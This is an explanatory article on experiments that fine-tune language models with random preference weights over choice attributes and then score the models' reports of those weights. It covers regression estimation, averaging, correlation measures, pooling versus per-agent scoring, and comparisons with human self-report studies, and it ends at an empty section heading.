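# Scoring language models' reports of preferences instilled by fine-tuning

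## An experiment in which the right answer is known

When asked why it recommended an apartment, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a reason such as the price or the natural light. Researchers who study model self-knowledge test whether such answers are true. In some studies, they give a model a set of preferences through extra training, then ask it how much each consideration counts in its choices. Because the researchers chose the preferences, they can score the model's answers against them.

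### Why a model's own account is hard to check

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer, and *plausible* if it persuades a reader, whether or not it is accurate. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary by task and model.

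*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a small case in which Claude, the company's model, misdescribed its own arithmetic. Claude correctly adds 36 and 59, but when asked how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside the model and instead found parallel paths, one of which estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. The answer was right and the explanation was the one most people would give, so a reader of the conversation had no reason to suspect an error. Finding the error took a tracing method that, at the time, needed a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

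*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such errors. A model's explanation comes from a further run of the network, with the answer already in its context, and this run is not guaranteed to involve whatever produced the answer. It could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. More transcripts do not help much. Suppose researchers know that a detail in a question changed the model's answer, but the explanation omits it. The explaining run may not have used the detail, or may have used it without mentioning it, and the transcript would be the same either way.

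Psychologists have a version of this problem with people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and that their explanations are mostly after-the-fact inference. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this claim numerically in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes, or of movies, that differed on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. To score those reports, the psychologists had to infer from the choices both the true weights and the method each person had used. Only 40% of participants combined all the attributes in the textbook way. The others took shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute.

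With a language model, researchers can set the weights themselves. They do it by *fine-tuning*: further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the reply the model should give. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters until such replies become likely. (Engineers call those parameters "weights" too. Here a weight always means the importance of an attribute in a choice.)

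### Attributes, weights and the choice rule

Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris, Keerthi Reddy and Jorge Morales built the experiment in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeats the design on models whose internals anyone can inspect, and describes the parts of the design formally.

An *attribute* is a measurable property of an option, such as the noise level of a hotel. A *weight* is a number that sets how strongly an attribute counts for or against an option. A positive weight on noise means more noise is better, a negative weight means less is better, and a weight near zero means noise hardly matters. In a *binary choice*, the model chooses between two options, A and B.

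Attributes come in different units, so the choice rule first puts them on a common scale. It takes the option's value, subtracts the lowest value the attribute can have, and divides by the width of the attribute's range. The result is a normalised value between 0 and 1. An option's total score is then

U(x) = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + w₄n₄ + w₅n₅, with nᵢ = (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The rule picks the option with the larger total.

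Atkinson and colleagues print one trial in full, in which the mythical Prometheus chooses between two hotels. Hotel A is closer to the city centre than hotel B, quieter, newer and better rated, and its rooms are larger. Almost anyone would choose A. The attribute values in the table below come from that trial, but the ranges and weights are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Attribute | Hotel A | Hotel B | Range | Normalised difference, A − B | Weight | Contribution |
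|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre (miles) | 2.8 | 4.9 | 0 to 10 | −0.21 | 100 | −21 |
| Room size (square feet) | 458 | 428 | 200 to 500 | 0.10 | −20 | −2 |
| Guest rating (stars) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2 to 5 | 0.30 | 30 | 9 |
| Noise (decibels) | 37 | 46 | 30 to 60 | −0.30 | −10 | 3 |
| Age of property (years) | 0 | 2 | 0 to 40 | −0.05 | 40 | −2 |

The contributions add up to −13, so hotel A scores 13 points below hotel B. A Prometheus with these weights chooses B because his liking for distance outweighs A's better rating and quiet.

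### Training the choices and asking for the weights

Plunkett and colleagues call a character such as Prometheus an *agent*, a fictitious person on whose behalf the model chooses. Their first experiment had 100 agents, each with a different kind of decision and five attributes. Macbeth chose between condos, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. The characters helped to keep the decisions distinct and avoided a conflict with any earlier training that had taught the models to deny having preferences of their own. The team later ran similar experiments without characters, telling the model how to make its own choices, and found similar results.

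For each agent, the researchers drew five *target weights* uniformly at random from −100 to 100. The training data did not include these weights. It contained only the choices they generate under the rule above, 50 for each agent and 5,000 in all, each with the correct letter as the reply. A model trained on this data is called a *preference-trained model*.

Each decision prompt begins by telling the model that its job is to make hypothetical decisions on behalf of different people or characters. It then asks the model to imagine that it is Prometheus and to say which hotel it would prefer, answering only with the letter A or B. Two lists of five attribute values follow.

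A report prompt has the same scenario and two lists but a different instruction. The model must state, on a scale from −100 to 100, how heavily it believes it weighted each of the five attributes while making its decision. It must reply with the attribute names and numbers in a fixed format and leave out the decision. The wording is a little odd because it refers to a decision the model has not given in that conversation. Every prompt of either kind starts a new *context*, meaning that the model cannot see any earlier question or answer.

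The experiment produces two more sets of weights. *Learned weights* are the ones the model actually uses to choose after fine-tuning, which the researchers estimate with a regression on choices that were not in the training data. *Reported weights* are the ones the model states, averaged over several report prompts. To be correct, a report of how the model chooses has to match the learned weights, which can differ from the target. If the target weight for room size was 60 but the model chooses as though it were 40, the correct report is 40.

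The idea grew out of work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned models towards broad tendencies and asked the models to describe them. In one set-up, the training examples favoured a gamble on a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, and a typical question asked the model to rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later reused this set-up. Plunkett and colleagues replaced the single tendency with 500 separate weights, so that a report could be right about some weights and wrong about others, and the size of each error could be measured.

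### What the random draw and the fresh contexts rule out

Most people want more space and less noise, and a model can learn this from the human writing it is trained on. If the agents had ordinary tastes, the model could report them correctly without knowing anything about its own choices. Drawing the weights at random prevents this. An agent is as likely to want noise as quiet, so general knowledge about hotel guests gives the right direction for a weight only half the time and doesn't help predict its size.

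This protection is complete for the target weights but slightly weaker for the learned ones, because training is imperfect. Where a model's choices depart from the target, they plausibly shift back towards common-sense preferences, such as a preference for the larger condo. Plunkett and colleagues therefore also checked what the same two models report without preference training, and those reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights.

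Collecting choices and reports in separate contexts prevents a different shortcut. If a model's earlier choices were in the same conversation, it could infer its preference from them, just as someone who has picked the noisy hotel five times might conclude that they like noise. Its report would then be an inference that any reader of the conversation could have made.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of most claims that models can examine their own states, but they call this the most carefully controlled positive result in its literature. They add a qualification about *privileged access*, information a model has about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. An outsider cannot work out the weights from a single report prompt but can estimate them well by putting many choices to the model, which is how the researchers who ran the experiment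 obtained their answer key.

The two controls also don't show where the model's numbers come from. Besides teaching the model to choose as Prometheus would, fine-tuning might store a fact about what he likes. Morris and Plunkett raise this possibility themselves in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). A report based on that fact would be accurate but would not depend on the process it describes.

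### The first results, and what a score depends on

Plunkett and colleagues summarised the outcome with correlations. A correlation, written r, is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. *Decision fit* is the correlation between learned and target weights, and it measures how well the training instilled the target weights. It was .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. *Report accuracy* is the correlation between reported and learned weights. It was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

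The high decision fit shows that both models had taken on most of the randomly drawn weights, so they had something definite to report. Their reports recovered a fair part of those weights, although nobody had trained them to report anything. The smaller model had slightly higher decision fit and slightly lower report accuracy. This is a first hint that choosing by a set of weights and stating them are separate abilities, though the gaps are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

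Whether .54 is a good score depends on three choices, one of which is the measure used. Suppose an agent's learned weights are 100, −60, 20, 40 and −80, and the model reports 50, −30, 10, 20 and −40. The correlation is 1 and every sign is correct, but each number is half what it should be, and the average error is 30 points. The right measure therefore depends on whether the scorer needs the actual weights or only the relative importance of the attributes.

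Interpreting a score also requires a *ceiling*, the best score a report could get given the noise in the data and the answer key used. The learned weights are estimated from a limited number of choices, so they contain some error, and even a report that described the model exactly would score below 1 against them. A correlation of .54 is a better result if the ceiling is .70 than if it is .95.

The remaining choice is the *comparison predictor*, another source of guesses about the same weights, such as the model before its preference training or a different model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows how this choice can change what we conclude from a result. Blandfort and Pawar studied ordinary behaviour rather than instilled preferences, and asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. When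 the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at .04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to .24. The models also answered the same questions about capable AI agents in general, and those answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well, at .28. Without that comparison, the .24 might have been taken for modest self-knowledge.

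## Estimating the weights a model uses and the weights it reports

Researchers have to estimate both the learned weights and the reported weights, and their methods can raise or lower the same model's score.

### From choices to learned weights

Estimating the learned weights starts with the normalised differences between the two options, such as the 0.30 for guest rating in the Prometheus trial. Each trial has five differences, d₁ to d₅, and the choice rule uses nothing else about the trial.

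The next step is a *logistic regression*, which relates the differences to the probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), with S = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅.

When S is 0, the two letters are equally likely, and A becomes more likely as S rises. b₁ to b₅ are *coefficients*, one for each attribute. Software finds the coefficients that make the model's actual choices most probable, and these serve as the learned weights.

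In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fitted this regression to 50 new choices per agent. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable reply. A model that assigns option A a probability of 52% therefore produces the same data as one that assigns it 98%.

Atkinson and colleagues recorded the probability that the model chooses A, which statisticians call a *soft label*. This probability gives the value of S, while the chosen letter shows only whether S is above or below 0. S equals the natural logarithm of P(A) / (1 − P(A)), which is about 0.08 at 52% and 3.9 at 98%. If a model followed the formula exactly, five suitable trials would be enough to solve for the five coefficients, which helps explain how the team could use only 16 decisions per agent. Standard logistic regression accepts only definite choices, so they entered each trial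 twice, once as a choice of A and once as a choice of B, weighted by the probability of each. If the probability of A is 98%, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02.

| Step | Plunkett and colleagues | Atkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data from each decision | Letter A or B | Probability of A |
| Decisions per agent | 50 | 16 |
| Intercept | Yes, by software default | No |
| Limit on coefficients | Standard normal prior | L2 penalty with C = 1.0 |
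| Target weights | As drawn | Rescaled so that the largest is 100 or −100 |
| Fitted coefficients | Standardised for the correlation | Rescaled in the same way as the targets |
| Report prompts per agent | 10 | 24 |

An *intercept* is a constant added to S to account for any tendency to answer A regardless of the options. Without one, this tendency can bias the estimated weights. For example, if hotel A were the noisier hotel in 11 of 16 trials, a model that tended to answer A would appear to prefer noise.

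### Why choices leave the scale open

The weights invented for Prometheus put hotel A 13 points below hotel B. Doubling all his weights would widen the gap to 26 points, but he would still choose B. Doubling wouldn't change his choice between any other pair of hotels either, so researchers can recover the ratios between the weights from his choices alone, but not their overall size.

This appears in the regression as a technical problem. Suppose some set of coefficients predicts every choice correctly, so that S is positive whenever the model chose A and negative whenever it chose B. Multiplying those coefficients by any number greater than one makes all the observed choices more probable, so no finite set of coefficients fits best. Statisticians call this *complete separation*, and it is likely to arise when a model has learned its rule well.

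Both teams prevent it by penalising large coefficients. Plunkett and colleagues use a standard normal *prior*, a starting assumption that each coefficient is probably near 0 and unlikely to be above 2 or below −2. Atkinson and colleagues use *L2 regularisation*, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients from the measure of fit. Their multiple is one half, which gives the same penalty as a standard normal prior.

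The penalty then sets the scale. By a rough calculation, perfectly consistent choices between randomly drawn options, recorded as letters, give coefficients with an overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of about 3 with 50 choices and about 1.7 with 16, regardless of the target weights. Soft labels give a finite scale without any penalty because the recorded probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. But that scale measures how decisively the model picks a letter, which can change with further training even if the ratios between its weights do not. Atkinson and colleagues remove the scale by rescaling.

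Plunkett and colleagues left the target weights as drawn, so one agent's strongest weight might be 95 and another's 60. This difference leaves no trace in the choices, yet it counts in a correlation that pools the weights of all the agents. The loss turns out to be small. Let m be an agent's largest absolute weight as a share of 100, and let vᵢ be each weight divided by that largest one, so that wᵢ = 100·m·vᵢ. The choices can reveal v but not m. For uniform draws, m is independent of v, and the average of v is 0. The correlation between the full weights and v alone is therefore

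E[m]·E[v²] / √(E[m²]·E[v²]·E[v²]) = E[m] / √E[m²],

where E means the average over many agents. The largest of five uniform draws has E[m] = 5/6 and E[m²] = 5/7, which gives .986. With five draws, the largest is usually not far from 100, so agents differ little in scale. With only two attributes the figure would be .94. The prior fixes the combined size of the coefficients and not the largest one, but the same calculation for combined size still gives about .98. The missing scale therefore explains very little of why decision fit was .84 and .87 instead of 1.

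### Collecting and averaging the reports

Reports must be in a fixed format, a JSON object (a machine-readable list of names and numbers), but the report prompt does not explain what a negative number means. A model that strongly prefers quiet could answer 80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the correct weight is −80. Morris and colleagues asked people about importance and direction separately. Participants found the first version of the direction question confusing, so later studies asked them which of two otherwise equal options they would prefer.

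A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so each number can depend on the ones before it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) makes this point about five estimates from a single call. If the model first gives distance a weight of 100, it may set the other four weights relative to that. The 500 reported weights may then provide fewer than 500 independent tests. Plunkett and colleagues calculated their margins of error with a regression that has no term for the agent, so those margins may be too narrow.

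Each report prompt for an agent shows a different pair of options, and averaging reduces the influence of any one pair. If the errors in separate answers were independent, averaging 10 answers would cut the typical error to 32% of its original size, and averaging 24 would cut it to 20%. The same model could therefore score higher under the second recipe than under the first. The average is also likely to be more accurate than the single answer a user would get.

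Averaging cannot remove an error that all the answers share, such as a bias towards what most people like. Averaging can also hide disagreement between answers. If a model reports 60 for noise in half its answers and −60 in the other half, the average is 0, the same as if it had always reported that noise does not matter.

Both teams discard invalid answers. Plunkett and colleagues drop those that omit or invent attributes, for example. Atkinson and colleagues require valid JSON, a number for every entry and exactly the five expected names. They supply the opening bracket and quotation mark to make valid answers more likely. For one comparison between pairs of models, they keep only pairs in which both models gave valid reports at least 90% of the time.

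Discarding invalid answers does no harm if the failures are random. But if a model fails more often on agents whose preferences it cannot report, those agents' averages are based on fewer answers. An agent with no valid answers drops out, which raises the score calculated from the rest. Readers therefore need to know how many answers the researchers discarded for each agent.

### What a number from a model measures

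Even valid numbers may be coarser than the scale suggests. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models how confident they were in their answers to test questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and they still favoured round numbers when the scale had odd limits such as 0 to 73. On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

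Rounding alone would not make a model's reports much less accurate. If a model knew its weights exactly but could report only −100, −50, 0, 50 or 100, the correlation between the rounded and exact values would still be .97 for uniformly distributed weights. Habitual answers are a bigger concern. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases, and only 79% of those answers were correct. A model that reports 50 for any attribute it is unsure about would lose far more accuracy than one that rounds.

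Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested whether some of the lost detail is still present in the model's output probabilities. They asked models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with *probes*, measurements of the network's internal activity along a direction associated with each state. Taking the most probable digit gave ratings that bunched on a few values. They also calculated an expected rating by multiplying each digit by its probability and adding the results, which raised the rank correlation with the probe from .35 to .44 for happiness and from .28 to .39 for interest. Reports collected at temperature 0 may therefore contain less detail than a model could report, though averaging over ten prompts probably recovers some of it.

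The same work gives a reason for caution about what the ratings measure. An early version, based on 40 conversations, found that ratings from one small model tracked its internal states with rank correlations of .40 to .76. A later version covered eight models, with 100 conversations per model and probe readings before and after the rating question. Asking the question shifted the probed state, and the ratings mostly tracked the shifted state. The ratings were also only weakly specific to the model. A model's ratings of its own state were associated with its ratings of the user almost as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person.

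Preference experiments are less exposed to both problems. The choices come from separate contexts, so asking for a report cannot change the choices used to score it, and because the weights are random, a generic answer earns almost no credit. But random weights do not guarantee that a model does the same internal work when it reports weights as when it chooses, and Martorell and Bianchi's results make that risky to assume.

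### Learned or target weights as the answer key

Researchers can score a model's reported weights against the weights it learned, which measures whether the model describes what it does, or against the target weights, which measures whether it has recovered the rule behind its training examples. The two scores can differ when training is incomplete. For example, the target rule might favour small, noisy hotels while the model keeps some of its original preference for space and quiet.

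| Attribute | Target weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | 40 | 40 |
| Room size | −60 | 20 |
| Guest rating | 80 | 100 |
| Noise | 60 | −20 |
| Age of property | −20 | −40 |

The target and learned weights correlate at .47. If the model reported the target weights, its report would score 1 against them and .47 against the learned weights. The report would describe the training rule perfectly but get two of the five signs wrong as a description of the model's behaviour. For example, if offered two hotels that differ only in noise, the model would choose the quieter one while reporting that it likes noise.

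The published averages are not enough to determine how far the keys diverge in practice. For GPT-4o, learned weights correlated with the targets at .84 and with the reports at .54. Given those two figures, the correlation between reports and targets could be anywhere from about 0 to .91, so researchers have to calculate it separately. Even then, a higher score against the targets than against the learned weights does not necessarily mean that the model has memorised the rule, because the learned weights contain estimation error that lowers their correlation with the reports, while the target weights are exact.

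In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of correct reports. The examples gave the target weights, because common sense might predict a model's departures from the target and the team did not want to train models to report them. They still scored the resulting reports against the learned weights. Atkinson and colleagues normally score against the learned weights too, but they switched to the target weights when they disabled parts of a model's training layer by layer. Disabling the training in a layer can change the model's choices as well as its reports, and the target weights gave them a fixed standard for scoring.

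### If the model does not follow a linear rule

The regression produces five coefficients regardless of how the model makes its choices. Suppose a model rejects any hotel louder than 50 decibels and otherwise ignores noise. The fitted weight for noise will be an intermediate value that depends on how many test hotels fall on each side of the limit. A reported weight of −100 or 0 would describe part of the model's behaviour, but either could count as an error.

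Other rules are harder to detect. Morris and colleagues considered one in which people note which option is better on each attribute but ignore by how much. Suppose distance from the centre has a weight of 100 and rating a weight of 30, both positive, so greater distance and a higher rating both count in a hotel's favour. Hotel A is slightly farther out (a normalised difference of 0.05), and hotel B has a much better rating (a difference of 0.90). The linear rule gives A 5 points and B 27, so it picks B. The counting rule gives A the full 100 and B 30, so it picks A.

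For their human participants, Morris and colleagues fitted six possible rules, including the linear one, and averaged the weights from all six according to how probable each rule was given the person's choices. In simulations, this procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of artificial decision-makers. It needed many choices, so each participant made 100.

Neither language-model study fits alternative rules in this way. The linear assumption is more reasonable there, because a linear rule generated the training choices. Atkinson and colleagues also required a decision fit of at least .9 in their paired comparison, partly to ensure that the models' real rule was close to linear. This threshold would detect many departures from linearity, but probably not the counting rule. A model that counted advantages using the target weights would still favour the attributes with the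 largest weights, so the regression would give those attributes the largest coefficients and decision fit would stay high. A better check is to test which rule best predicts choices the researchers left out of the fit.

Morris and colleagues argue that fitting the wrong rule adds noise and so makes people look less accurate than they are. This is likely when the reports are right and the fitted weights are wrong. But a model that used the counting rule and reported weights of 100 and 30 could score well, even though the five numbers it reports cannot show that it ignores the size of every difference. When Morris and colleagues asked people directly about their method, between 35% and 47% identified it fully, compared with 17% expected by chance, while the average correlation for their weights ranged from .57 to .86.

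## Correlation and rank agreement

Researchers score a report by reducing two lists, the learned weights and the reported weights, to one number. Suppose a preference-trained model chooses and reports as follows.

| | Distance to centre | Room size | Guest rating | Noise | Age of property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 80 | 40 | −20 | −60 | 10 |
| Reported weight | 60 | 70 | −10 | −90 | −5 |

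The report has the broad pattern right, but it swaps the two strongest positive weights, exaggerates the dislike of noise and gets the direction of the smallest weight wrong. Three common measures give it almost the same score (.93, .90 and .92), though their scores can differ widely on other reports.

### Pearson, Spearman and cosine

*Pearson correlation* is the r used so far. It compares how far each weight lies from the average of its own list:

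r = Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²),

where Lᵢ and Rᵢ are the learned and reported weights for attribute i, and L̄ and R̄ are their averages. Here the averages are 10 and 5. The learned weights deviate from theirs by 70, 30, −30, −70 and 0, and the reported weights by 55, 65, −15, −95 and −10. The products of these deviations add up to 12,900 and the squares to 11,600 and 16,600, so r = 12,900 / √(11,600 × 16,600) = .93. Doubling every reported weight, or adding 20 to each, would leave r unchanged.

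*Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between an attribute's two ranks and n is the number of attributes. The report swaps the top two attributes and keeps the other three in order, so Σdᵢ² is 2 and the score is .90. Because the score depends only on the order, a report of 4, 5, 2, 1 and 3 would also score .90, although it gives noise a positive weight.

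*Cosine similarity* uses the same formula as Pearson correlation but without subtracting the averages:

cos = ΣLᵢRᵢ / √(ΣLᵢ² · ΣRᵢ²).

The cosine similarity for the example is 13,150 / (110 × 129.3) = .92. In *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009) explain geometrically that Pearson correlation moves the origin to the average of each list, while cosine similarity keeps it at zero. They worked with citation counts, which are never negative, so their cosines ran from 0 to 1, but with signed weights the range is −1 to 1.

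There is a good argument for keeping the origin at zero when comparing preference weights. A model's choices determine whether each weight is positive, negative or close to zero, and leave open only the overall size of the weights. Cosine similarity ignores only that overall size. Pearson correlation also ignores the position of zero, which the choices determine.

The next table scores four reports against the learned weights above. Its last column estimates how often someone choosing by the reported weights would pick the same hotel as the model. If the differences between two hotels are equally likely to point in any direction, this share is 1 − θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees whose cosine is the similarity. The formula is only approximate for real hotel pairs.

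| Reported weights | Pearson | Spearman | Cosine | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, −10, −90, −5 | .93 | .90 | .92 | 88% |
| 100, 80, 50, 30, 65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .53 | 68% |
| 100, 10, −5, −10, 0 | .82 | 1.00 | .82 | 80% |
| 90, 0, 10, −80, 5 | .89 | .60 | .89 | 85% |

The report of 100, 80, 50, 30 and 65 gets a perfect score on both correlations because it is the learned weights halved, with 60 added to each. A reader would conclude from it that the model likes noisy hotels, and would predict the model's choices less accurately than from any other report in the table.

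Neither language-model study scores its reports with cosine similarity. Over many agents this may make little difference, because randomly drawn weights average close to zero. But if a model tends to report positive numbers, for example, that bias would lower the cosine similarity without changing the Pearson correlation. The choice of measure also matters for a single agent, because the average of five uniform draws from −100 to 100 is typically about 26 points from zero.

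### Pooling the agents or scoring each one

Plunkett and colleagues pair each of the 500 learned weights with the report for the same attribute and analyse all the pairs together. They standardise the weights by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of spread), then fit a regression line. The slope of the line equals the correlation if the learned and reported weights have the same spread. The 95% intervals were .47 to .62 for GPT-4o and .42 to .59 for GPT-4o-mini.

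Atkinson and colleagues compute one correlation for each agent and then average the correlations. They write the score as "corr" without specifying Pearson or Spearman, though "corr" usually means Pearson.

If researchers standardised each agent's five learned weights and five reported weights separately before pooling, the pooled correlation would equal the average of the per-agent correlations. The two measures therefore differ only in whether they reflect differences between agents in the average and spread of their weights.

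Differences in spread usually lower the pooled score. Suppose a model reports every agent's weights in perfect proportion, but at full size for half the agents and at a fifth of full size for the rest. Each agent's correlation is 1, while the pooled correlation is about .83. Choices do not reveal the overall size of the weights, so it seems wrong to penalise a model for scaling them inconsistently across agents.

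Differences between group averages can raise or lower the pooled correlation. Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, simulated two groups of 100 points with almost no correlation within either group (.01 and .08). One group had higher values on both variables, so merging them produced a correlation of .76. In another simulation, correlations of .72 within each group fell to .20 after merging.

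In an extreme case, a model might know only the average of each agent's five preference weights and report that number for every attribute. Its reports would not show which attributes matter more, yet the pooled correlation would be 1/√5, or about .45. There is no sign that GPT-4o does this, but some of its pooled correlation of .54 could still come from tracking agents' averages. Researchers could help settle this by computing the correlation for each agent from the same data and averaging the results.

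That imaginary model would have no per-agent score, because correlation divides by the spread of the answers, which is zero when they are all identical. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 participants said they wanted from AI responses with how they rated actual responses. To isolate relative priorities, it standardised each person's seven importance ratings, and for the same reason it had to exclude the 33 people who gave all seven the same rating. If a language model answers 50 for everything when it hasn't learned an agent's preferences, excluding those agents would make its average score misleadingly high.

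### How little one agent's score means

A correlation based on five attributes is very noisy. When reports and learned weights are unrelated, per-agent correlations average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(5 − 1), or .5. Spearman correlation is also coarse, since with five attributes and no ties it can take only 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of .1. Of the 120 possible orderings, 5 give a correlation of .9 or higher. If a model's reports were unrelated to the learned weights for all 100 of its agents, about four agents would still reach the .90 of the worked example by chance.

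Averaging across agents removes most of this noise. Over 100 agents, the standard deviation of the average is .05 when there is no relation, about the same as for a pooled correlation with 500 independent points. Atkinson and colleagues evaluated some of their models on 32 agents to save computation, which raises the standard deviation to about .09. Averaging leaves a small downward bias. For normally distributed weights with a true correlation of .54, the average correlation over sets of five is about .49, so a per-agent average can be slightly lower than a pooled score for the same reports.

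At an early point in training, one of Atkinson and colleagues' models had an average report accuracy of about .25, with wide variation between agents. This variation does not establish that the model's underlying accuracy differed between agents, because correlations over only five attributes are noisy and would vary widely even if it were the same for every agent. The team found a correlation of only .20 between the agents' individual scores and a measure taken inside the network, and noise in the scores may be part of the reason.

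The team also used single scores to choose the models for their paired comparison. Each model had learned one new agent, and the team kept only pairs in which one model scored below .3 and the other above .9. Unrelated reports would score above .9 only about 2% of the time, so the high group is probably sound. The lower limit is less reliable, because a model whose reports truly correlated with its weights at .6 would score below .3 about a quarter of the time. The team's main comparison held when they repeated it without any of their selection rules, so it does not depend on these cut-offs.

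*rmcorrShiny* describes a tool for *repeated measures correlation*, a compromise between pooling and separate scores. The method estimates one linear relation shared by all individuals while allowing each a different average. This would remove the kind of inflation that Saccenti describes without relying on a hundred noisy scores. For preference weights, averaging the agents' cosine similarities may be better still, since cosine similarity ignores the scale of each agent's weights but keeps zero as the reference point.

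### The same choice in human data

Morris and colleagues report both kinds of score for the same people. They recruited 300 participants for each of their three main studies, and 235 to 251 remained in each after exclusions. Participants chose among homes in two studies and movies in the third, and had to wait seven seconds before each choice. One home study used the same pairs for everyone, and the other used new pairs for each person. In the movie study, participants later had to watch the trailer of a movie they had picked, so their choices had a small consequence.

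Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale from not at all to completely. These ratings, combined with their answers about direction, gave reported weights from −1 to 1, the same range as the fitted weights. In another arm of the study, observers who saw all of a person's choices estimated that person's weights less accurately than the person did.

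The psychologists calculated the pooled score by fitting one regression to everyone's standardised weights, letting the baseline and the slope vary between people and between attributes. They calculated the individual score by computing a Pearson correlation over each person's nine attributes and averaging these correlations.

| Measure | Homes, same pairs | Homes, new pairs | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
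| Pooled coefficient | .65 | .74 | .52 |
| Mean per-person correlation | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| Pooled, without people who used one attribute | .44 | .58 | .43 |
| Per-person, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Pooled, without near-zero reported weights | .43 | .55 | .44 |
| Per-person, without near-zero reported weights | .75 | .80 | .51 |
| Mean absolute error | .13 | .12 | .21 |
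| Share of information | 79% | 81% | 72% |

The per-person score is higher than the pooled coefficient in every study, by .15, .12 and .05. Removing people who relied on a single attribute widens the gap, to .31 in the study where everyone saw the same homes. These people made up about half of the sample in the home studies and 15% in the movie study. Anyone who named the right attribute scored close to 1, which raised the per-person average. But because these people had extreme weights and mostly reported them correctly, they raised the pooled coefficient even more.

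Two other causes of the gap are more plausible, and only the first comes from pooling. People may use a rating scale differently, with one person going up to 90 and another stopping at 40, which lowers a pooled score but not a per-person one. The regression also has terms for the attributes, which absorb tastes that most people share. A per-person correlation counts those tastes as accuracy, even though a participant who reports liking good kitchens and disliking traffic will often be right without any special self-knowledge.

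The check on near-zero weights tests whether people score highly merely because they know which attributes they ignored. Morris and colleagues dropped every attribute with a reported weight between −.05 and .05, and the per-person averages barely changed. However, because this filter uses reported weights, it also removes cases in which someone wrongly claimed to have ignored an attribute. Using only each person's three highest-weighted attributes gave averages of .71, .80 and .42, but a correlation over three points is noisier still.

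The absolute errors look small on a scale two units wide, again partly because so many weights are 0. Someone who used a single attribute has one weight of 1 or −1 and eight weights of 0, so reporting 0 for all nine would produce an average error of only .11. The share of information, which estimates how much the reports reveal about the fitted weights, is more useful here because it favours people with complex patterns of weights.

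The choice of score affects how models compare with people. After training on examples of correct reports, the two models in Plunkett and colleagues' second experiment reached correlations of .74 and .75. The team calls this similar to the highest recorded human correlation, which they give as about .80, but that figure is a per-person average, while the models' figures are pooled. The pooled human correlations, which range from .52 to .74, are more comparable, and by that measure the trained models did at least as well as people in any of the three studies. Even this comparison is loose, because the human participants were reporting tastes they already had and had nine attributes to report.

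How far a result exceeds expectations also depends on the score. Morris and colleagues described the home studies and the per-person measure to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of .44. This prediction is .36 below the result for the study with the same pairs, but only .21 below that study's pooled coefficient.

### When linear and rank correlation disagree

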